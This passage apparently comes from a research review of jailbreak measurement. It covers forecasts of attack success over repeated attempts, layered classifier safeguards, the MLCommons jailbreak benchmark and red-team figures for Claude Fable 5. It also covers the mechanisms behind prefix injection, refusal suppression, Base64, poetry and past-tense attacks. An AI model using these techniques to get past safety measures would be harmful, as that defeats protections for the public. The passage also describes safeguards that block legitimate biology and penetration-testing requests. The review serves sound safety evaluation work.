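| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

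Over all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the full results support 1.66. The comparison makes SABER look somewhat better than it is, because the simple method predicts almost no growth after 100 attempts. An average error under two points is still small enough to be useful, and the error rose only to 2.9 points when the researchers fitted the distribution to 40 requests.

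SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two. The Best-of-N forecasts also tended to be too low where success rates were high. This is likely because the number of unbroken requests falls faster than a fixed power law.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α).

In the example, reaching 90% would take about 39,000 attempts. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it would take about 2,000. A larger α therefore means faster growth, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point. In the three cases they report, they used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many attempts would bring the rate to 95%. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

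SABER treats the attack, the model and the judge as a single random process, so it also extrapolates the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over many attempts. A forecast can therefore be close to the measured success rate even when both are far above the rate of real harm.

### Is one Beta distribution enough?

In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported a case where a Beta distribution fitted badly. They disguised harmful requests as code-completion tasks and sent each one 100 times to models protected by SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. Many requests never succeeded, so the researchers used a zero-inflated Beta distribution, which assumes that some share of requests can never succeed and that the success rates of the rest follow a Beta distribution.

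| Model | Measured, 100 attempts | Fitted, 100 attempts | Forecast, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The forecast success rates for 1,000 attempts are lower than the rates already measured with 100, so they can't be correct. Zhang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from them. They attribute the error to the shape of the data, which they describe as bimodal, with some requests succeeding on nearly every attempt and many others succeeding rarely.

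That can't be the explanation for Gemma. The attack succeeded only 22 times in 10,000 attempts on that model, spread over 15 requests, so it can't have succeeded more than eight times out of 100 on any one request. The fitting method is a more likely cause. The researchers chose parameters that matched summary statistics such as the average, whereas SABER chooses parameters that maximise the probability of all the counts. SABER's formula also starts from the measured rate at n attempts, so its forecast always matches that rate and can't decline from there. The result is a reason to fit a Beta distribution carefully, but it doesn't show how well SABER would do on the same data.

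The zero-inflated model assumes that some requests can never succeed, but after 100 failures, such a request looks the same as one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If a fifth of the requests can never succeed, the success rate levels off at 80% as attempts increase, whereas under an ordinary Beta distribution it eventually approaches 100%. Both models may fit a small test equally well, and only more attempts on the resistant requests can distinguish them.

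### An exponent that changes

A different objection comes from Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September. Biroli argues that the success rate doesn't follow a power law with a fixed exponent at all. In his model, request i has a barrier E_i, and an attempt on it succeeds with average probability

p_i = e^(−E_i).

The barriers follow a normal distribution, so the success probabilities follow a log-normal one. This distribution contains fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, and the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate.

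The effect appears in the values that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B. His formula implies that about 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase divides the unbroken share by about five, and the second by about 17. A fixed power law through the first two values would have left about 1.3% unbroken after 10,000 attempts. This difference would also explain why earlier forecasts of attack success tended to be too low.

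Biroli ran the attack on 400 AdvBench requests and compared each forecast with the actual share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen models, the log-normal forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the forecast from SABER's Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The log-normal forecast was also more accurate on requests left out of the fitting.

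Two details make this result less impressive than it sounds. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts differed only where both put the success rate above 99.9%. Biroli also fitted the forecasting model to 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to each version. That is 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the 10,000-attempt run he was forecasting. The results are good evidence about the shape of the curve, but they don't show that the forecasting model works well from a small sample.

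The experiments also used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the alterations added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, though Biroli found the same pattern with changes to characters. Much of the main analysis relied on a lenient judge. In a blind check, a person agreed with only 14% of the successes that judge counted on one model, compared with 79% of those counted by HarmBench's classifier. The log-normal forecasts were still more accurate than the Beta forecasts under the stricter classifier.

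### The exponential crossover

Some researchers have found that success rates eventually rise even faster. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, added strings from attacks such as GCG to harmful requests and drew many answers to each. Without an attack, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. On weaker models under attack, it fell as

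C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where k is the number of answers and C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor is exponential, so it dominates once k is large.

Halder and colleagues explain this through the most resistant requests. If some requests almost never get an unsafe answer, the average share of requests still without one falls more slowly than exponentially. But if a strong attack gives even the safest request a 0.1% chance of an unsafe answer, at most 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, of requests can remain without one after 10,000 answers each. On the stronger model in their comparison, the attack did not have this effect, and the power law persisted.

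Biroli offers a less interesting explanation for such a crossover. Every test has a finite number of requests, one of which is the hardest. Once attacks on nearly all the others have succeeded, the average depends only on that request, whose curve is exponential, like that of any single request. A larger set would probably contain a harder request and delay the crossover. When Biroli took random subsets of his data, the crossover did come later in the larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues give a similar explanation for Llama 3 8B.

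This doesn't settle what happened in the experiments by Halder and colleagues, because Biroli did not repeat them with GCG strings. Finding out would require running the same attack on a much larger set of requests. If the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success, the crossover should stay where it is. A judge that wrongly counts a small share of harmless answers as successes would also create such a minimum, so people would have to check the late successes.

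### Many users who each ask once

The forecasts so far are about one attacker who keeps trying the same request. A provider also has to consider many users who send different requests once each. If their requests have success probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_n, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

The same number of attempts can give very different results depending on whether one attacker repeats a single request or many users each send their own. Suppose that 1% of requests succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt and the rest never succeed. An attacker who picks a request at random and tries it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of success, because the request is probably one that never succeeds. If 1,000 users each pick a request at random and send it once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

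Across many users, the result depends mostly on the average success probability. But a small test can badly underestimate that average if rare queries account for most of it. For example, if one query in 10,000 has a success probability of 0.5 and the rest have a probability of zero, a test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of including none of the queries that can succeed. A set of 90,000 queries would include about nine.

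Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this situation. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.0001 will almost certainly get a safe answer in an ordinary test, but it is still much riskier than a query at 0.0000001. The method measures these small probabilities and extrapolates from the ten largest:

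1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), so that higher scores mean riskier queries.
2. For the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.
4. Convert the score back to a probability.

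Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest values follow nearly the same pattern, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the magnitude by two thirds again, giving about 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

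To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they computed the probability that the target model would write one specific sentence containing harmful instructions. This takes one run of the model per query instead of thousands of sampled answers. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

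When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by much more, typically a factor in the thousands. In a safety test, it is better for a forecast to be too high than too low. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for an alternative method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

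A tenfold error also matters more at some probabilities than at others. If the true probability is one in a billion, a forecast of one in 100 million is harmless, but confusing 5% with 50% could change a decision to release a model. A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer needs. The researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword specific to the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. However, a keyword is only a rough sign that an answer contains useful instructions.

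They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 single queries would produce the harmful sentence, which could be high even when no individual query was likely to succeed. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A provider might learn more from the expected number of harmful answers, which is the number of queries times the average probability, because the chance of at least one approaches 100% for any large service.

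The riskiest query also matters because someone who finds a query that works half the time can publish it for thousands of people to use. Users are then no longer drawing their queries at random, so a forecast that assumes they are will be too low.

### What the forecasts assume

All these methods assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that respond to earlier failures. Attempts can also be less varied than they seem. In an early version of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent the same code-based prompt to a model 100 times at temperature 0, which amounted to a single attempt. To check for this, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, unless the defence returns a stock refusal.

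The forecasts also assume that the requests stay the same. The α and β in SABER describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that these values may change if the requests do. Jones and colleagues draw their test queries and simulated deployment from the same source, but real users find new uses for a model. The largest test in that study was also far smaller than the traffic of a popular service.

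The forecasts also do not allow for an attacker who switches to a better method. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long prompt full of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this combination reached a 74% success rate in 274 attempts, while Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000. The power law for Best-of-N alone implies a rate of only about 51% after 274 attempts. An adaptive attacker could depart from the forecast even further.

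Account bans work in the opposite direction. Sending 10,000 garbled versions of a harmful request is conspicuous, and none of these forecasts includes the chance that the provider notices. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that after each failure the provider closes the account with probability d. The chance of success before the account closes is

p / (p + d − p × d).

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, this is about 9%, compared with 63% for 1,000 attempts without bans. An attacker with ten such accounts would have about a 61% chance of success, so the number of accounts may limit the attacker more than the number of attempts. Bans can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and they do little about users who each ask only once.

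## Reading the figures reported for deployed systems

Account bans are only one of the safeguards a commercial service adds around its model. Separate programs may also check each request before the model processes it and each answer before the user sees it, and any of them can stop an attack. The success rate of attacks on the service reflects all these safeguards, so it can be far lower than the rate for the model alone.

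### The safeguards around a model

Most of these checks use classifiers. An input classifier looks for dangerous requests, and an output classifier looks for dangerous answers. Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, its leading public model at release in June 2026, as smaller AI systems separate from the model. CyberScoop reports that the service switches to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, for requests on a few restricted topics.

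A tester therefore needs to record which model wrote each answer. A harmful answer from Opus 4.8 after the handover is a failure of the service but not of Fable 5, and it is probably less useful to an attacker than one from Fable 5 would have been.

The provider also writes a system prompt, instructions that the software places before the user's messages. Users usually can't see it. It may differ between the chat application and the API, so the same model can refuse a request in one product and answer it in another.

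Some safeguards work more slowly than real-time classifiers. In 2025, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks alongside its classifiers. An hour-long test gives these little time to take effect, and if the company has exempted the tester's account from bans, the test leaves out that obstacle too.

Safeguards can also be hidden. Fable 5 launched with restrictions on using it to develop frontier language models, and at first the service didn't tell users when they applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and made them visible. A tester who ran into a hidden restriction could easily have mistaken it for a lack of ability in the model.

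The system behind a product name changes too. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safety report accompanying the model, on 9 June and corrected it on 11 June. Fable 5 went offline the next day and came back around 1 July with a new classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. A success rate for biology requests measured in June therefore describes a different system from one measured in September.

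Anthropic announced these changes. When a provider changes a classifier or a system prompt without announcing it, outsiders may notice only that they can't reproduce an old result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an October update to two models and includes new safety evaluations, but the models kept their names. A published rate therefore needs a date and a product as well as a model name.

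### The model's rate and the system's rate

Suppose that an input classifier lets an adversarial prompt through with probability q, that the model then gives a harmful answer with probability m, and that an output classifier lets that answer through with probability r. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

system success probability = q × m × r.

With q = 0.1, m = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the model fails 60% of the time but the system fails only 1.2% of the time. But the three numbers have to come from the same attack. A cipher that hides both the request and the answer could raise q and r to nearly 1, and the system would then be barely safer than the model alone.

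The distinction can also explain disputes about whether someone has jailbroken a service. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak and emphasised its classifiers. A prompt can overcome a model's own refusals, which raises m, while the classifiers still block the most dangerous material.

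The clearest evidence of the difference comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio, an outside group that works on biological risks, tested several configurations and described the tests in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One benchmark contained requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With the system's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

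With full production safeguards, every version refused the task throughout the assessment, so tests of the complete service alone would have shown no difference between the early model and the corrected one. But until the correction, the service relied almost entirely on its classifiers to stop these requests, and an attack that got past them would probably have succeeded.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Running the same attack on both would show how much Fable's extra safeguards reduce its success rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 covers jailbreak robustness and real-time safeguards in separate sections, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Readers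 of such cards should check which configuration each number describes.

### Effort, universality and blocked harmless requests

When attacks rarely succeed, the effort each success requires can be more informative than the success rate. Evaluators such as the British government's AI Security Institute therefore look at how long experts take to find a jailbreak and whether it is universal, meaning that it works across a whole set of harmful requests.

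Anthropic ran a public bug bounty to look for jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but found two that worked on specific tasks.

If discoveries came at a steady rate, two in 1,000 hours would mean an average of one every 500 hours, but with only two events, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 4,000 hours. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average search time as short as about 330 hours. The totals also imply 100 attempts per hour, so many attempts were presumably automated or minor variations on one another, and an hour of such work is not equivalent to an hour of a specialist's time.

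A system with no known universal jailbreaks may still have partial ones. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic's launch announcement reported no known universal jailbreaks but didn't specify whether testers had found partial ones. The system card shows that they had found two task-specific jailbreaks.

The capabilities a jailbreak unlocks can matter more than the number of jailbreaks. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred non-citizens from using Fable 5 and its sister model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the government reportedly acted because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. There was no indication in the bounty's results that this would happen so soon.

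Anthropic later developed and proposed a severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score has four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover the method (Quartz, 2026). An attack success rate measures none of these directly. It also does not measure the loss of answer quality that some jailbreaks cause, so Zhu and colleagues tested that loss separately on Anthropic's models.

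A low attack success rate may only mean that the service blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Even with a much more accurate classifier, most blocked requests will be harmless if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will correctly block 99 and wrongly block 9,999.

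Whether a block counts as a mistake depends on the provider's policy. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. These professionals consider the block a false positive, but Anthropic intends it because attackers could also use the work. Percentages of total traffic can also mislead, because a restriction that affects 0.03% of all traffic could still affect most requests in one small field.

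### The MLCommons benchmark

Bounties and company tests use different requests, attackers and judges, so their results rarely support comparisons between systems. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried to standardise the whole procedure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, compares each system's answers to plain requests with its answers to the same requests under attack.

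The researchers chose the requests in three steps:

1. They sent about 12,000 public prompts to 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, according to the benchmark's judge.
2. In each category of harm, they kept the 75 prompts that the most models had handled safely.
3. Two people picked 24 of the 75, favouring short and direct requests that an attack could easily transform.

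The selection produced 264 requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It excluded prompts that all 12 models handled safely, so the baseline rate doesn't represent harmful requests in general.

MLCommons took 12 attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, covering all eight categories in its own classification of jailbreaks. The team tried different settings for each attack on about 15 other prompts and kept the settings that worked best against three models. Each attack was a single message, with no revision after a refusal, so the benchmark measures resistance to known static attacks.

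The judge, a group of language models, gives each answer two marks, each from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either mark makes the answer a violation, so an answer that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions is still a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

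The targets were eight popular open-weight models. Attacks raised the average rate of violations from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase that MLCommons calls a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The results for some of the categories were:

| Category | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
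| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Attacks had the largest effect where models refused plain requests most reliably, which makes sense because an attack can add little if the model already answers the plain request. But each category's baseline comes from only 192 answers to plain requests (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three answers. For sexual content, the 95% margin of error on the baseline is at least 5 percentage points, so the apparent improvement under attack could be due to chance.

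Role-play and template attacks produced violations 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%. The rates for encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small text changes ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. Some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests, which would make those attacks look weak for reasons unrelated to safety.

Model size apparently mattered even more. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average implies that the five larger models had an average gap of roughly zero. Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) produced fewer violations under attack than on plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the transformed requests, or given answers that the judge couldn't decode. The benchmark results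 don't show which explanation is correct, and an attacker who adapts to the model could get a very different result.

The judge's published error rates also don't fit the benchmark results. On answers with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them had been safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so its false-positive rate there can't have been above about 19%. Correcting the benchmark's results with the published error rates would give a negative success rate. The labelled answers came from just 15 requests and were probably harder to judge. MLCommons advises against treating the absolute rates as precise.

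All of its grades except the top one depend on how a system's violation rate compares with a reference model's. For example, a system with at most half the reference's rate gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times that rate gets "Poor". This comparison removes errors that affect all systems equally, but not errors that the judge makes more often on one model's answers.

The gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons warns that the drop doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The smaller models in version 1.0 had about the same gap as before.

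### Comparing figures for Claude Fable 5

Two figures reported for Fable 5 do not show that the success rate of attacks fell from 5.4% to under 1%. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks had a 5.4% success rate. A few weeks later, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the government's ban "in over 99% of cases".

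| | 5.4% success | Over 99% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| System | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 with a new classifier |
| Subject of the test | Offensive cybersecurity tasks, mostly simple | One known jailbreak technique |
| Attacker's freedom | Can go back and try another approach when blocked | Uses the technique that the classifier should catch |
| Attempts | Up to 400 turns | Single cases |
| What the rate counts | Successful attacks | Blocks by the classifier |

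The two figures aren't comparable in any of these respects. The 5.4% was measured with an attacker that could change its approach, while the 99% measures how well a classifier catches a technique its developers already knew about. The 99% could be accurate even if the overall success rate had not changed, since attackers could use other techniques.

The same automated test produced a fairer comparison, with success rates of 56.6% against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is the harder service to attack in this way, but weaker evidence about the models themselves, because Anthropic adjusts its cybersecurity safeguards to each model's ability and groups Opus 4.8 with much less capable models than the one behind Fable 5. The rates also depend on the tasks, some of which were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful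 jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by an outside group, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covered far more requests. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. Most successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. This fits the earlier results on adaptive attacks.

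In that version, three language models rechecked every apparent success and the majority decided. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five judges to agree. The new rule can lower the success rate even if the answers stay the same. If each judge independently recognises 80% of real successes, a majority of three would accept about 90% of them, but four out of five would accept only 74%. The stricter rule also lets through far fewer false positives. The study applied it to all three models, so their rates in the later version are comparable with each other, but not with rates from the earlier version.

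### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can't normally switch off a service's classifiers or read its system prompt, so they can't tell which safeguard stopped an attack. SecureBio could do so because OpenAI supplied special configurations, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards, but it had only 18 days between first access and its final report.

Independent benchmarks may exclude commercial services. MLCommons left closed models out of version 1.0 of its benchmark partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, and partly because it wanted to control who stored its prompts. As a result, the version 1.0 figures don't cover Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

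Testers have reasons to withhold detail. Publishing a working attack makes misuse easier, and nobody can centrally patch open-weight models already downloaded. Developers can also train on published prompts, or tune their models to score well with a published judge, which raises scores without making the models safer. MLCommons therefore keeps its attack prompts, code and judge configuration private. It also withholds each model's results by category of harm, because it can't yet give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

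When the requests are secret, readers can't inspect them for the kinds of faults that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a public set. To help with this, MLCommons keeps complete records that authorised auditors and researchers can examine. Anthropic announced a programme through which security researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. These reports can prove that a safeguard fails, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them without a count of the attempts that didn't work.

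## Explaining success by how models are trained

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why attacks work, both based on how developers train aligned models. It called them competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and later papers on jailbreaks still use both terms.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about making tea. The attacker asks how to make tea and tells the model to begin its answer with a promise to help. Beginning that way is harmless, and training penalises the model for ignoring harmless instructions. Once the model has written the promise, a refusal is an unlikely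 continuation, because people who promise to help usually go on to do so. Wei and colleagues call this attack prefix injection. In a related attack, refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the words that refusals normally contain. Both attacks are examples of competing objectives.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned to read Base64 from the internet without seeing any examples of refusals to Base64 requests. If the attacker encodes the question about tea, the model can still understand and answer it, but its safety training may have no effect. The same could happen with unusual output formats, or with a harmful request in the middle of many unrelated ones.

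Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. OpenAI based GPT-4's training on its method for InstructGPT, which rewarded the answers people preferred but penalised the model for drifting away from the original model and for getting worse at predicting pre-training text. Safety therefore had to compete with other aims even during safety training. Larger models also gain new abilities, and safety training has to cover each of them.

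### The tests in *Jailbroken*

Wei and colleagues used the two explanations to design attacks, then tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, together with popular jailbreaks from the internet. Their main set had 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. They set the temperature to 0, read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic response as a success, whatever its quality. Some of the results were:

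| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same, but opening with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 | 56% | 66% |
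| Those three, plus rules on style, content and format | 94% | 81% |

These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons between rows are still useful, because each control changes one part of an attack and keeps the rest the same. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules in refusal suppression, for example by inviting the model to apologise, the attack's successes on GPT-4 fell from eight requests to none. This is good evidence that the content of the rules mattered, not just the presence of a long list. The evidence for prefix injection is weaker, because replacing the promise with "Hello!" cut its successes on GPT-4 from seven to two, and neither version worked on Claude.

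The Base64 results fit mismatched generalisation less neatly. On GPT-4, encoding both the request and the answer succeeded on eleven requests, while encoding only the request succeeded on three. The two should have worked about equally well if an unfamiliar form were enough to get a request past safety training. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but encoding only the answer succeeded on just one fewer request on GPT-4, and on Claude the order was reversed. They suggest that an encoded answer helps because what the model has already written affects whether it refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. Mismatched generalisation therefore seems to explain only part of the success of their main example of it.

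The strongest combination also succeeded on 93% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, although both models refused these requests in plain form. This shows that the explanations were useful for designing attacks. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because an attack can work for a reason its designer didn't have in mind. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies kept the details of the models private.

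### Similar attacks on newer models

Attacks based on the same ideas still work on much newer models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports harmful answers to encoded requests from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others. Encoding requests in ordinary Base64 had a limited effect on two open Qwen2.5 models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), with about a fifth of the answers scoring above 0.3 on the StrongREJECT scale.

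An unusual style, like an unusual encoding, can make a harmful request succeed. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems. Their harmless example describes a baker's secret oven and ends by asking how to make a layered cake. With one attempt each, the poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models from nine companies. The team also used a language model to turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which succeeded about 43% of the time. How much the verse contributed is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives success rates up to 18 times those of the prose versions, while its introduction gives up to three times.

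In 2023, an attack that Wei and colleagues labelled "poems" succeeded on only 12% of requests to GPT-4 and Claude. The two studies used different prompts, requests and judges, so comparing them doesn't show that models have become more vulnerable to poetry.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, hid harmful procedures in 40 cyberpunk stories and asked models for a literary analysis of the plot. They report a 71.3% success rate across 26 models. The average for all 40 stories may be lower, because the same overall figure appears in their breakdown by type of risk, which is captioned as covering the ten best-performing prompts. They attribute the attack's success to the combination of unusual style, fictional setting and analytical task. This account draws on both of the 2023 explanations.

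### What mismatched generalisation predicts

If mismatched generalisation is right, an encoding should be useless against a model that can't read it. Results so far support this. Base64 succeeded on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 91% of the answers were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't follow the encoded text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* left out ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, because the open models it tested couldn't decode it. Wei and colleagues had suggested that GPT-5 might follow ROT13 instructions even though GPT-4 could not do so reliably. Zhu and colleagues also found that only the stronger models they tested could decode some ciphers. However, these results show only that a model must understand a request to answer it, not that it answers because of a gap in its safety training.

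A more direct test is to fill the supposed gap and see whether the attack stops working. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, did this with an attack that merely rewords a request in the past tense, as in "How did people make tea?" On GPT-4o, one past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 1% for the direct version, and 20 attempts raised the rate to 88%. (Two other judges put the last figure at 65% and 73%.)

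They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the resulting models on 50 other harmful requests, with 20 attempts at each, and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
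|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

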